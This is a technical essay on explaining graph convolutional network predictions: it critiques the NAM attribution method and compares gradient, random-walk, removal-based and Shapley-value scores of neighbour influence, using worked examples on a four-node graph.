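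The scores also do not add up to the logit z. Including a's own score of 0.233, they total 1.748, more than twice z. Doubling every feature in the graph would double z but quadruple the scores, so scores for different targets are hard to compare.

Adding ReLU helps a little by setting c's hidden value to 0, which removes the route with the wrong sign and leaves c with a score of −0.079. That score has the right sign, but c's contribution in the network with ReLU is −0.204. The scores of b and d do not change.

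The second rule's wording suggests that it reduces each layer score to a single number. If so, this causes another problem in a real GCN, which has many hidden units per node. Suppose a neighbour raises one active hidden unit by 1 and lowers another by 1, and the next layer weights these units by 1 and −1. Ignoring edge weights, the neighbour contributes 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 to the logit. But its first-layer score is 1 − 1 = 0, so multiplying that score by any later one also gives 0.

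Xie and Lu may, however, have computed something better than their printed formulas suggest. They say that the third rule connects the layers by the chain rule, which would multiply the first layer's score by the second layer's derivative alone, without the middle node's hidden value. The introduction to the Chinese version also describes the method as collecting the gradient along all routes, then multiplying it by the node's original features. That is gradient times input, and it gives the correct scores of 0.444 for b, 0.408 for d and −0.510 for c. The printed formulas also contain smaller mistakes. For instance, the formula for the target's own score puts an equals sign between two routes that it should add. The formulas are therefore weak evidence of what the code did.

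Later work shows how to combine layers without the double count. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) score each route, which they call a walk, by nesting one attribution inside another. Their simplest version first divides the logit among the messages that reach the target in the last layer. It then divides each message's score, such as the 0.742 for the one from b, among the messages that reached its sender in the layer before. This step splits up the hidden value instead of multiplying by it again, so d's route through b gets 0.408. If the network has no bias terms, the scores of all walks add up to the output.

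Keeping the walks separate also shows whether a node matters by itself or through its connections, which a node score cannot show. Adding up the scores of the walks that start at the same node gives the ordinary node score. But a full explanation takes one forward and backward pass per walk, which requires a lot of computation around a hub.

In *A Gradient-Based Explanation Method for Node Classification Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kim, Ryu and Lee also multiply one score per layer, but they rank a node's own features rather than its neighbours. Their scores are derivatives, so no hidden value enters the product twice. However, the product uses the same node and column number in every layer, although a feature can also affect the output through other nodes and hidden units.

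### Drawing the scores

Because a heat map of 1,433 words would be of little use to a reader, Xie and Lu instead draw the graph around the target, which they call Node Importance Visualization. Each node's size shows its contribution, and its colour shows its predicted class. They give one example per network, showing only one-hop neighbours, although the method also scores those two hops away. The largest neighbour is paper 919 for paper 1358 in Cora, 2064 for 1422 in CiteSeer, and 14751 for 11450 in PubMed. Xie and Lu don't report what happens to these predictions when the largest neighbour is removed.

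The Chinese version sets node sizes by applying a softmax to the scores over the neighbourhood, so the sizes are positive and add up to one. For the correct contributions in the four-node graph, the sizes are 43% for b, 41% for d and 16% for c. Neighbour c has the largest effect, but because its contribution is negative it is drawn smallest, and even a neighbour that contributed nothing would be drawn larger. Xie and Lu noticed that softmax hides the sign and added a formula to restore it, but as printed the formula takes the sign of the softmax value, which is always positive. Colour doesn't help, since a neighbour's own predicted class does not show whether it supported or opposed the target's.

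The StellarGraph tutorial avoids this in a similar picture of a Cora paper by drawing supporting nodes as circles and opposing nodes as diamonds, with size again showing importance. It then sets the features of each node in the neighbourhood to zero in turn and draws a second picture from the resulting changes in the prediction. According to the tutorial, the two pictures look similar, but it gives no figure for their agreement. The neighbourhood has 202 nodes, so a reader can check the large ones by eye but hardly the rest.

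### The deletion test

Xie and Lu tested NAM on the Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed networks, using the usual 1,000 test papers in each. For each test paper, they ranked all neighbours within two hops by contribution, deleted a growing percentage of them starting from the top, and recorded the model's accuracy. They then repeated this with the neighbours in random order. On Cora, accuracy fell clearly faster with NAM's order than with the random one, which they took as confirmation that the method finds the neighbours that influence the decision.

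The result is some evidence that the ranking carries information about the model, but it is the only result. The paper describes three datasets but shows a curve only for Cora, with no table of values and no repeated runs, so the reader can't tell how much the random curve varies between shuffles. The paper also doesn't say whether deleting a neighbour changed the weights of the remaining edges. Di Mauro and colleagues show that a deletion that changes those weights is a different intervention from silencing the neighbour's messages.

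Xie and Lu write that NAM does better than "other attribution method", but their experiment compares it only with random order. That is a weak test, because a ranking that simply put one-hop neighbours first might also beat random order.

The four-node graph shows why this matters for the doubtful formula. Suppose deleting a neighbour means setting its feature to zero, and a's true class is positive. The multiplied layer scores delete d, then b, then c. Gradient times input deletes b, then d, then c. In both orders, the predicted class flips at the second deletion, when z reaches −0.121, and flips back at the third. In the other four possible orders, it never changes. Both rankings therefore beat random order by the same margin, although one set of scores gives c the wrong sign. On this graph, beating random order doesn't show which formula is correct.

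A comparison with other methods would have been more informative, as tests by Schnake and colleagues suggest. They added nodes to an empty graph in the order of their scores and averaged the model's output over the steps, so higher values are better. For a GCN that judges the sentiment of sentences, five methods scored between 19.3 and 20.2 and random order scored 15.3, so the methods differed from one another by less than a quarter of their lead over random order. But on one synthetic task with a different type of graph network, gradient times input did worse than random order, scoring −0.87 against 0.04.

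NAM's scores also explain a paper's true class instead of its predicted class, so for a misclassified paper they don't show what led the model to its answer. Accuracy cannot reveal this, because it cannot fall any further when the prediction is already wrong. Llorente and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure for this reason.

Outside a benchmark, the true class is usually unknown. A lender who wants to explain a new customer's credit score, for example, has only the model's prediction and would have to use the predicted class in NAM's formulas instead. The formulas need no other change, but the Cora curve does not show how well this works for papers whose predicted and true classes differ.

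## How does influence change with distance from the target node?

Xie and Lu's test does not show whether ranking neighbours by distance alone would also beat random order. That depends on how a GCN divides influence between near and distant nodes. Researchers studying this usually define influence as the size of the gradient of one node's output with respect to another node's features.

### Zero beyond K hops

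In a GCN with K layers, the features of a node more than K hops from the target cannot reach it, so they have no influence on the target's logits, whatever the trained weights are. Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves this for any network that passes features along at most K edges in sequence, and notes that running several branches in parallel does not extend the limit.

*LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) presents a privacy attack that uses influence to infer a graph's edges. The attacker, who can query a trained GCN but cannot see its graph, scales up one node's features slightly and records how much every other node's logits change. In a one-layer GCN, any change reveals an edge. In a deeper, K-layer GCN, a change shows only that the two nodes lie within K hops of each other, so the attacker guesses that the pairs with the largest influence are linked. Wu and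 colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, because influence also depends on the features and the trained weights.

A node's features can affect the target only from within K hops, but its presence can affect it from one hop further out, as it did when node e was three hops from a. A node K + 2 hops away changes no edge weight on any route to the target, so neither its features nor its presence has any effect.

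### A random walk from the target

Xu and colleagues found that a random walk can describe how influence spreads inside the receptive field. The walk starts at the target and takes K steps, each time moving to one of the current node's neighbours or staying put, with every option equally likely. For a GCN that takes a plain average over neighbours, and under an assumption about ReLU, each node's expected share of the influence equals the probability that the walk ends there.

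The proof starts from the path sum, in which a path counts only if all its hidden units are active. Xu and colleagues assume that every path is active with the same probability ρ, so on average ReLU scales every path by ρ. The trained weights then contribute the same factor to every route through the graph. This factor and ρ cancel when we scale the scores to add up to one. Each node's score is then a sum over its routes, with a factor of 1/degree for each step, which is the walker's probability for that node.

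In the four-node graph, the walker at a stays, moves to b or moves to c, each with probability 1/3. It can move to d only from b, again with probability 1/3, so it reaches d with probability 1/9 ≈ 0.111. The last two columns below show the GCN's gradients, rescaled to add up to one.

| Node | Two-step walk | GCN gradient, no ReLU | Share, no ReLU | Share, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.358 | 0.310 |
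| b | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.310 |
| c | 0.278 | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.190 |
| d | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.087 | 1 | 1 |

Without ReLU, the walk and the GCN differ only because the standard GCN weights edges by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) instead of taking a plain average. The GCN's gradient for node j is therefore exactly the walk's probability times √(d_t/d_j), where d_t is the target's degree. Nodes a and b have the same degree as the target, so their gradients equal their walk probabilities. Nodes c and d have degree 2 and the target has degree 3, so their gradients are 1.22 times their walk probabilities.

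Xu and colleagues consider this difference small, especially when the two degrees are close, but it is large for hubs. The most-linked paper in Cora has 168 links, according to *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning* (Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025). If the target has three links, the factor for that hub is √(4/169), so the GCN gives it about 15% of the weight that the walk predicts.

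The assumption about ReLU is harder to defend. Whether a unit is active depends on the features and the trained weights, and a single prediction has one fixed pattern of active units, not an average over many. In the example, ReLU blocks every path through c's hidden unit and none through b's, so d's share rises from 0.125 to 0.190 and c's falls from 0.313 to 0.190. The proof also averages the gradient before taking absolute values, whereas the influence score takes absolute values first. If two paths have weights 1 and −1 and each is independently active half the time, the average gradient is 0 but the average absolute gradient is 0.5.

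Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that trained GCNs came close to the theory. Their evidence is heat maps of influence and walk probability around the same node, which readers must compare by eye. They also trained GCNs with residual connections, which add a node's previous representation to its new one. Influence in these networks resembled a "lazy" walk that is more likely to stay at the same node at each step.

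If the walk described trained networks exactly, the entries of Âᴷ would rank neighbours in the same order as gradient size. These entries are therefore a baseline that takes little compute and is harder to beat than random order. If a gradient method ranks neighbours no better than they do, it gains nothing from using the words in the neighbours' papers.

### Single nodes and whole rings

The walker has to choose among all of a node's neighbours, so a hub reduces the influence of each node behind it. If b has m neighbours with a single edge, including d, the gradient for each is 0.408/(m + 2), again without ReLU.

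| Nodes behind b | Gradient of b | Gradient of each node behind b | Total, one hop (b and c) | Total, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.562 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.410 | 0.340 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.360 | 0.400 |

With 100 nodes behind b, each has about a hundredth of c's influence, but together they have more than b and c combined. A ranking of individual neighbours would put all 100 at the bottom, so a user who looked only at the top of the list would conclude that nodes two steps from the target hardly matter. Node b also loses most of its own influence, although its features haven't changed.

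A large total absolute gradient does not necessarily mean a large effect on the prediction. If all 100 nodes have the feature 3, they add 1.20 to z. If half have 3 and half have −3, their contributions cancel, but the total absolute gradient is still 0.400.

Liang and colleagues discuss whether to add up or average the influence of the nodes at a given distance. They imagine a road-like grid in which only one node at each distance has any influence. The number of nodes at each distance grows in proportion to the distance, so the average shrinks towards zero while the sum stays the same. They choose the sum for measuring how far a network reaches. But a user who wants an explanation of one prediction needs more than the sum, because it can be the same whether one distant node matters a lot or a hundred matter slightly.

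Distance in hops is also a poor guide to a single node's influence if several routes lead to it. Adding an edge between c and d turns the four-node graph into a square, and d now reaches a through both b and c. Its gradient rises to 0.222, the same as for b and c. If a fifth node also links a and d, the gradient for d is 0.250 and that for each direct neighbour is 0.168. Wu and colleagues' attacker would guess wrong in this case. Effective resistance, which treats each edge as a unit resistor, reflects the extra routes. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) calculates it as the average length of a random walk's round trip between two nodes, divided by twice the number of edges. The effective resistance between a and d is 2 in the original graph and 1 in the square, although they remain two hops apart.

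How quickly influence falls with distance depends on where the target node is in the graph. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a social network from Google Plus. In its densely connected core, a random walk soon covers almost the whole graph, and every node has nearly the same small share of the influence. A walk that starts in a tree-like part stays among a few nodes for about five steps, then reaches the core and suddenly spreads out.

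### A ceiling on the gradient

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, derive an upper bound that does not need the assumption about active paths. Suppose node s is exactly K hops from the target t in a network with K layers, and each node has a single feature. Then

|∂h_t/∂x_s| ≤ (αβ)ᴷ · (Âᴷ)_ts

Here h_t is the target's final representation. The constant β limits how steeply a message can change with the sender's features, and α limits how steeply a node's new representation can change with the messages it receives. In a GCN, both come from the trained weights and the slope of ReLU, which is at most 1. The factor (αβ)ᴷ is the same for every node at that distance, and (Âᴷ)_ts is the total edge weight of the K-step routes from s to t. If that total is small, the gradient must be small unless the trained weights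 are large.

For the GCN, the path sum gives a similar bound for closer nodes too, because ReLU can remove a path but never strengthen it. However, a large entry in Âᴷ doesn't guarantee a large gradient. Node c has a total weight of 0.340, but its gradient with ReLU is 0.136.

Topping and colleagues use a binary tree to show how fast the bound can shrink. They give the entry of Âᴷ for a node K hops away as ½ · 3^−(K−1), which falls to a third with each further hop. If self-loops are counted, each further hop divides the entry by four, because an inner node is connected to its parent, its two children and itself. The number of nodes at the edge of the receptive field doubles with each hop, so the sum of their entries falls only by half.

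This problem is called over-squashing. The receptive field may grow exponentially with depth, but each node has to pass on everything it has received in a vector of fixed length. Kipf and Welling's Cora model, for example, has to summarise each paper and all its neighbours in 16 numbers. Under-reaching is a different problem, in which the network has too few layers to reach the relevant nodes. Adding layers fixes under-reaching, but over-squashing can persist in networks deep enough to span the whole graph.

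Topping and colleagues trace over-squashing to edges that bridge otherwise separate neighbourhoods. They give each edge a curvature. If the edge belongs to no triangle or four-node cycle and both its nodes have other neighbours, its curvature is 2/dᵢ + 2/dⱼ − 2, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the nodes' degrees, excluding self-loops. Under these conditions, a citation between two papers with 50 links each would have a curvature of −1.92, close to the minimum of −2. Topping and colleagues prove that near an edge with sufficiently negative curvature, many nodes two hops apart influence each other very little on average over two layers.

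### How far trained networks reach

Since 2025, several groups have used gradients to measure how much of the receptive field trained networks use. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, define a node's range as the average distance of its influence:

range(t) = Σ_j |∂h_t/∂x_j| · distance(t, j) / Σ_j |∂h_t/∂x_j|

They show that, for linear functions, no other formula satisfies a short list of requirements. One requirement is that a node whose output copies the feature of a single node r hops away has range r. Bianchi instead uses R90, the smallest number of hops that contains 90% of the influence. In the four-node graph without ReLU, the range of a is 0.77 and its R90 is 2, because the nodes within one hop hold only 87% of the influence. With 100 nodes behind b, the range rises to 1.11.

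Theory suggests that range grows slowly with depth. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues, 2025) considers an endless line of nodes without self-loops, where the weights after each layer follow Pascal's triangle. After three layers they are 1, 3, 3, 1. After ten layers, by the same rule, 89% of the weight lies within four hops and the two outermost nodes share 0.2%. Bianchi notes more generally that a walk of T steps mostly ends about √T hops from its start, because it keeps doubling back. A network that repeatedly averages over neighbours therefore needs roughly four times as many steps to double its range. Methods that combine positive and negative weights can spread influence faster.

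Bamberger and colleagues first checked their measure on a task with a known answer. They trained linear GCNs with residual connections to reproduce five rounds of GCN averaging on a line of nodes, which has a range of only 1.33. Deeper models came close to that value and made smaller errors. They also measured networks trained on VOCSuperpixels, where each node is a patch of an image and the model labels the object the patch belongs to. Three networks that pass messages along edges, one of them a GCN, settled at a range of 2 to 3 hops, while two models that let every node attend to every other reached about 10. Models with longer ranges were more accurate on this task. On two tasks about small proteins, the same three networks stayed at about 1 hop throughout training, and the models with longer ranges did worse.

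Liang and colleagues measured 16-layer networks on a wider set of graphs. They built road networks in which the label of a junction depends on how far one must travel to reach junctions up to 16 hops away. Their results for the GCN are:

| Graph | Nodes | Largest distance in hops | Range of 16-layer GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 169,000 | 25 | 1.34 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 24,000 | 46 | 1.92 |
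| Cora (citations) | 2,700 | 19 | 2.56 |
| Paris (roads) | 114,000 | 121 | 4.86 |
| London (roads) | 569,000 | 404 | 6.09 |

Even on roads, the average unit of influence travels less than half of the 16 hops available. On both citation graphs, extra layers also lowered accuracy, which fits Kipf and Welling's finding that two or three layers work best. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured range depends on the model as well as the task. On ogbn-arxiv, another 16-layer network, GCNII, had a range of 3.5.

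An average can also hide a complete failure to use distant nodes. Bianchi trained several networks, none of them a plain GCN, to copy one of five labels from a marked node to another between 2 and 10 hops away, then tested them at longer distances. One network with a theoretical limit of 20 hops was right 95% of the time at 20 hops and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, at 21. Four others with the same limit had already fallen to about 20% at 15 hops, and changing the source's label no longer reliably changed their answers. The theoretical limit was therefore far beyond the distance at which these four had learned to use information.

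Bamberger and colleagues and Liang and colleagues sum absolute derivatives over all of a node's outputs, so their measures, like Xu and colleagues' influence score, are not specific to a class. This is a weakness when the aim is to explain a classification. Bianchi instead uses a single score, such as the margin between classes. For discrete features, such as whether a paper uses a word, Bianchi also replaces the derivative with the change in that score after swapping the node's features for others that the task allows. Such a swap can switch hidden units on or off, an effect that a derivative at one point does not capture.

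## What does removing a neighbour measure?

A derivative shows what a tiny change in a neighbour's features would do, whereas removal attribution takes the neighbour away and runs the trained model again. The simplest version, leave-one-out removal, does this for one neighbour at a time:

score(j) = z(all neighbours) − z(all neighbours except j)

A positive score means j supported the class, and a negative score means j opposed it. The method needs only the model's output, not its derivatives, and it accounts for any hidden units that switch on or off when j is removed.

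In machine learning, "leave-one-out" can also mean leaving a node out of the training data and estimating what weights the model would then have learned, as in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025). *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends such estimates to added and deleted links, and accounts for how a missing link changes the messages.

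### Three ways to remove a node

Anyone who wants to remove a neighbour from a GCN has at least three options.

- **Deletion** takes out the node and its edges, and the GCN recomputes all edge weights. This is structural deletion.
- **Zeroing** sets the node's features to 0 but leaves the node in place, so it still passes on messages from others.
- **Suppression** blocks everything the node sends and keeps all edge weights as they were.

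The table gives the results for the four-node graph without ReLU, again calculated by hand. Each cell shows z after the removal, followed by the neighbour's score in brackets.

| Node removed | Deletion | Zeroing | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | −0.250 (0.981) | 0.287 (0.444) | −0.233 (0.964) |
| c | 1.597 (−0.866) | 1.242 (−0.510) | 1.075 (−0.344) |
| d | 0.615 (0.117) | 0.323 (0.408) | 0.323 (0.408) |

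Removing b flips the class of a under deletion and suppression but not under zeroing. Zeroing removes only the 0.444 that b's own feature contributes, because b still passes on d's feature and passes a's feature back to a. Suppression also blocks those two messages, which contribute 0.408 and 0.111. Deletion also cuts off d and then recomputes the weights. Since a has lost a neighbour, the weights of its self-loop and of a-c both rise to 0.5, which lowers z by a further 0.017.

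Reweighting matters much more for c. Suppression raises z to 1.075, but deletion raises it to 1.597. The extra 0.522 comes from the features of a, b and d, which reach the output with larger weights after deletion. This reweighting effect is slightly larger than the 0.510 that c's own feature subtracted.

Reweighting offsets most of the effect of deleting d. Node d's feature adds 0.408 to z, but deleting d lowers z by only 0.117. The deletion leaves b with one edge fewer, so a receives more of b's feature and more of its own feature by way of b. These gains add about 0.29 back to z. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that in a GCN's first layer, the whole difference between deletion and suppression comes from the surviving messages. The choice between the two also affects any test that removes neighbours.

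Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, replace a neighbour's features with the average of each feature over the whole graph, rather than with zero. They don't delete the neighbour because graph networks are fitted to particular kinds of graph, such as molecules, and perform poorly on isolated pieces of them. The choice of replacement can change the neighbours' ranking, as the choice of baseline can in integrated gradients. With the four-node graph's average of 1.125, b scores 0.194 and d scores 0.255.

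Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, treat the choice of removal method as a modelling decision, and it's hard to see how it could be anything else. Deletion suits questions about a graph in which the neighbour never existed, as when a lender suspects that a fraudster opened an account just to improve a credit score. Zeroing suits questions about the words in a neighbouring paper. Suppression measures everything the target receives through the neighbour, whichever node it came from.

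### Neighbours that act together

The deletion scores of b, c and d add up to 0.232, but deleting all three raises z from 0.731 to 1, so together the neighbours lower z by 0.269. The sum has the wrong sign because each score is measured with the other two neighbours still in the graph. For example, node d has a deletion score of 0.117 while b is present and 0 once b is deleted.

With ReLU, leave-one-out can miss a neighbour's effect altogether. Suppose the logit is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and two neighbours both have the value 1. Either neighbour is enough to bring the logit to 1, so removing one changes nothing and each gets a score of 0. Removing both, however, takes the logit to 0. If the logit is instead ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both neighbours are needed to bring it to 1. Removing either takes the logit to 0, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the logit.

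The first case is probably common in citation networks. If twenty neighbours share a topic, a model may well recognise that topic without any one of them, and leave-one-out would then score all twenty close to zero. One remedy is to measure each neighbour's effect with every combination of the others present or absent, and average the results.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, takes such an average. It divides the winnings of a game among the players, who in this case are the neighbours. Let v(S) be the target's logit when the graph keeps only the target and the neighbours in the set S. The Shapley value of neighbour j is

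φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets that do not contain j. The last bracket is the change j makes by joining S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the neighbours in S come before j in a random order. So we can also imagine adding the neighbours one by one, noting the change each one makes, and averaging over all possible orders.

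In the four-node graph, with deletion as the removal and a always kept, there are eight sets to run:

| Neighbours kept | z |
|---|---|
| none | 1.000 |
| b | 1.500 |
| c | −0.250 |
| d | 1.000 |
| b and c | 0.615 |
| b and d | 1.597 |
| c and d | −0.250 |
| b, c and d | 0.731 |

Three neighbours can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Change from b | Change from c | Change from d |
|---|---|---|---|
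| b, c, d | 0.500 | −0.885 | 0.117 |
| b, d, c | 0.500 | −0.866 | 0.097 |
| c, b, d | 0.865 | −1.250 | 0.117 |
| c, d, b | 0.981 | −1.250 | 0 |
| d, b, c | 0.597 | −0.866 | 0 |
| d, c, b | 0.981 | −1.250 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.737 | −1.061 | 0.055 |

Every row adds up to 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so the Shapley values do too. The table also contains the leave-one-out scores, which are the changes each neighbour makes when it is added last. Node c's Shapley value is more negative than its leave-one-out score because c has a stronger negative effect when a has few other neighbours to dilute it.

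Muschalik and colleagues list four conditions, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction with all players and the prediction with none. Two players get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output, and a player that never changes the output gets zero. If two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. In both ReLU examples above, the Shapley value gives each neighbour half of the logit.

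These conditions do not say what removal should mean, and the answer changes a good deal with the kind of removal:

| Neighbour | Deletion | Zeroing | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.737 | 0.444 | 0.760 |
| c | −1.061 | −0.510 | −0.344 |
| d | 0.055 | 0.408 | 0.204 |
| Sum | −0.269 | 0.342 | 0.620 |
| z with no neighbours | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.111 |

The neighbourhood as a whole counts against the positive class under deletion, but in favour of it under suppression and zeroing. The difference comes from the last row, where a has no neighbours. Deletion raises the weight of a's self-loop to 1, while suppression keeps it at 0.333 in both layers, which leaves only a ninth of a's feature. The zeroing column equals gradient times input, as it must in a linear network. In the suppression column, b and d share the 0.408 from d's feature equally, because the message needs both of them. This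 is one way to credit b for being d's only route to a.

A Shapley value still gives one number per neighbour and does not show which neighbours act jointly. Muschalik and colleagues therefore also score pairs and larger groups. For a pair, they take the change from adding both neighbours, subtract the changes from adding each alone, and average the result over the sets of other neighbours already present. A positive result means the two reinforce each other, and a negative one means they duplicate each other. With deletion, the interactions in the four-node graph are 0.374 for b and c, 0.107 for b and d, and 0.010 for c and d. The largest is between the two direct neighbours, b and c, which share no edge. It arises because c lowers z by 1.25 when b is absent and by less than 0.9 when b is present.

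Equal shares can also mislead someone who wants to pick a few neighbours to keep. Papillon and Miolane (2026) warn in *TopoSHAP* that Shapley values are unsound for selecting players when two can do the same job. In the first ReLU example both neighbours get 0.5, so a user might keep both when either one is enough. Twenty interchangeable neighbours would each get a twentieth of the credit, so a neighbour with a smaller but unique contribution could rank above all of them.

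### The cost of trying every subset

An exact calculation needs one run of the model for each subset of neighbours, and each additional neighbour doubles the number of subsets. The Cora paper in the StellarGraph tutorial has 201 neighbours, which form about 3·10⁶⁰ subsets.

Muschalik and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by leaving out every node outside the receptive field, which is possible if removing a node only replaces its features. For a model that classifies a whole molecule of 30 atoms, this cut the number of runs from about a billion to 7,693. The reduction is smaller when the model classifies a single node, because the target's whole receptive field remains. Heidari and Rabusseau report that the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the largest receptive field. On a molecule whose largest receptive field held 17 atoms, the method took 286,782 runs and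 about 15 minutes.

The shortcut also depends on the kind of removal. Muschalik and colleagues require that removing nodes outside the receptive field leaves a node's output unchanged. Deletion in a GCN breaks this condition, as in the example of node e, so the calculation would have to include one more hop.

Most methods only estimate the Shapley values. Papillon and Miolane draw T random orders and average the changes, which takes roughly T·n runs. With 100 orders and 201 neighbours, that is about 20,000 runs, compared with 201 for leave-one-out. Another approach runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a formula with one coefficient per neighbour, which approximates that neighbour's Shapley value. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025) compares two methods of this kind. GraphSVX scores nodes and could not explain all the papers in PubMed within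 ten hours. GNNShap scores edges and is about ten times as fast or more, because it runs many subsets at once on a graphics processor.

Sampling can also be inaccurate. On small molecules, where exact values are available, Heidari and Rabusseau found that GraphSVX's scores had an average cosine similarity to the exact ones of only 0.30 on one dataset and 0.45 on another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale. Their own method, which fits a more flexible formula whose structure mirrors the graph, reached above 0.99 on both. However, it has to fit a new formula for each molecule. In one timing test, it took 198 seconds to produce a single explanation, while an exact method took 12, so it saved time only when users asked many questions about the same molecule. These tests used graph-classification models, and the results may differ for citation networks with large hubs.

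Signed scores seem worth some effort. Akkas shows a Cora paper whose link with the largest effect is one the model would do better without. When Akkas averaged GNNShap's edge scores over all papers and removed the lowest-scoring 80% of links from Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell by less than 2%. Most other methods did worse at high removal rates, though on CiteSeer all the methods performed similarly.

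### Learning to predict removal scores

If many nodes need explaining, a second network can learn to predict the scores. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*, call their version LARA. It predicts the following score, where N is the set of all neighbours:

φ_j = average over all S containing j of [ v(S) − v(N without S) ]

Each term compares a set of neighbours that includes j with the set of neighbours left out. Every set without j is the complement of exactly one set with j, so the formula equals the average change that j makes when it joins a set, with all sets counted equally. This average is called the Banzhaf value in game theory. For the four-node graph with a always kept, it gives 0.736 for b, −1.063 for c and 0.053 for d, almost the same as the Shapley values. These scores add up to −0.274 rather than the total of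 −0.269, because Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total.

The Shapley value and LARA's score can differ more in large neighbourhoods. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, whereas LARA's formula gives each individual set the same weight. Most sets of neighbours drawn from 200 contain about 100, so LARA's score describes a neighbour's effect when roughly half of the others are missing. This may be quite different from its effect in the real graph.

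LARA's explainer is itself a GCN. It gives each node i a source vector p_i, for its effect on others, and a target vector t_i, for the effect of others on it. The predicted score of neighbour j for target i is the inner product p_j · t_i. Each node needs two vectors because influence can differ by direction, and a single vector would force the scores in both directions to be equal. A single-vector version did worse on all four datasets that Rong and colleagues tested.

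Training estimates scores by random sampling instead of computing them exactly. In each round, the procedure draws a random set containing j, runs the original model on that set and on the remaining neighbours, and updates a running average with the difference between the two outputs. The explainer then learns to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and this average. To save memory, each round uses only the nodes within K hops of the selected targets for the running averages and those within 2K hops for the explainer.

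Once trained, the explainer can process a whole batch of nodes in one pass. Rong and colleagues measured speed on ogbn-arxiv, with a two-layer graph network as the model being explained.

| Method | Explanations per second | Seconds for 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX | 0.95 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 9.35 | 12,101 |
| PGExplainer | 28.4 | 3,535 |
| OrphicX | 77.9 | – |
| LARA | 238 | 417 |

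The speeds cover only the time spent explaining. Training LARA takes many runs of the original model, and Rong and colleagues don't report the training time. A user with only a few predictions to explain might finish sooner with plain sampling.

LARA also scored best on most datasets for fidelity, which measures how predictions change after removing high-scoring or low-scoring neighbours. This result is partly built in, because subtracting one of the two standard fidelity measures from the other gives v(S) − v(N without S), the quantity LARA learns to predict. The paper presents this link as a theorem in the method's favour, and it is a good reason to expect high fidelity, but it also means the test can't show whether the score is the right one.

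A second test used artificial graphs in which the researchers knew which nodes determined the label. They measured how well each method's scores separated these nodes from the rest, on a scale where random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. LARA reached 0.913 on a graph-classification task. On three node-classification tasks it reached 0.466, 0.475 and 0.641, and the other three methods did about as badly. The test cannot show whether the methods fail on these tasks or the trained models use different nodes than the researchers expected.

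### NORA and a node's effect on the whole graph

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, start from a different question. Their example is a Twitter account, and they want to know how the predicted political leanings of all other users would change if it disappeared. Their influence score for node r deletes r, runs the model again and adds up the changes over every other node:

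F(r) = Σ_{i ≠ r} ‖p_i(graph) − p_i(graph without r)‖₁

Here p_i is the list of class probabilities for node i, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute changes over the classes.

This score does not explain any one prediction. We can see the difference in the four-node graph by summing the absolute changes in the logits of all remaining nodes.

| Node deleted | Change in a | Change in all other nodes together | Total |
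|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.981 | 1.171 | 2.152 |
| c | 0.866 | 0.464 | 1.330 |
| d | 0.117 | 0.954 | 1.071 |

d's total is not much lower than c's, but c matters about seven times as much for the classification of a, because nearly all of d's influence is on b.

An exact calculation removes each node in turn. Li and colleagues' approximation, NORA, needs one forward and one backward pass for all nodes together. It starts by splitting the effect of a removal into three terms:

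1. **Lost embedding.** The neighbours of r no longer receive its hidden values.
2. **Changed edge weights.** The neighbours' degrees fall, so their remaining messages get different weights.
3. **Spread to further hops.** The hidden values of other nodes have already changed in earlier layers, and they pass these changes on.

We can compute the three terms for the target's last layer when we delete c from the four-node graph. Losing c's hidden value of −0.342 raises z by 0.140. The larger weights on a's self-loop and on the edge a-b add 0.231. The changes in the hidden values of a and b add 0.335 under the old weights. The three terms sum to 0.705, while the true change is 0.866. The missing 0.160 comes from the weights and hidden values changing together, which a first-order approximation ignores.

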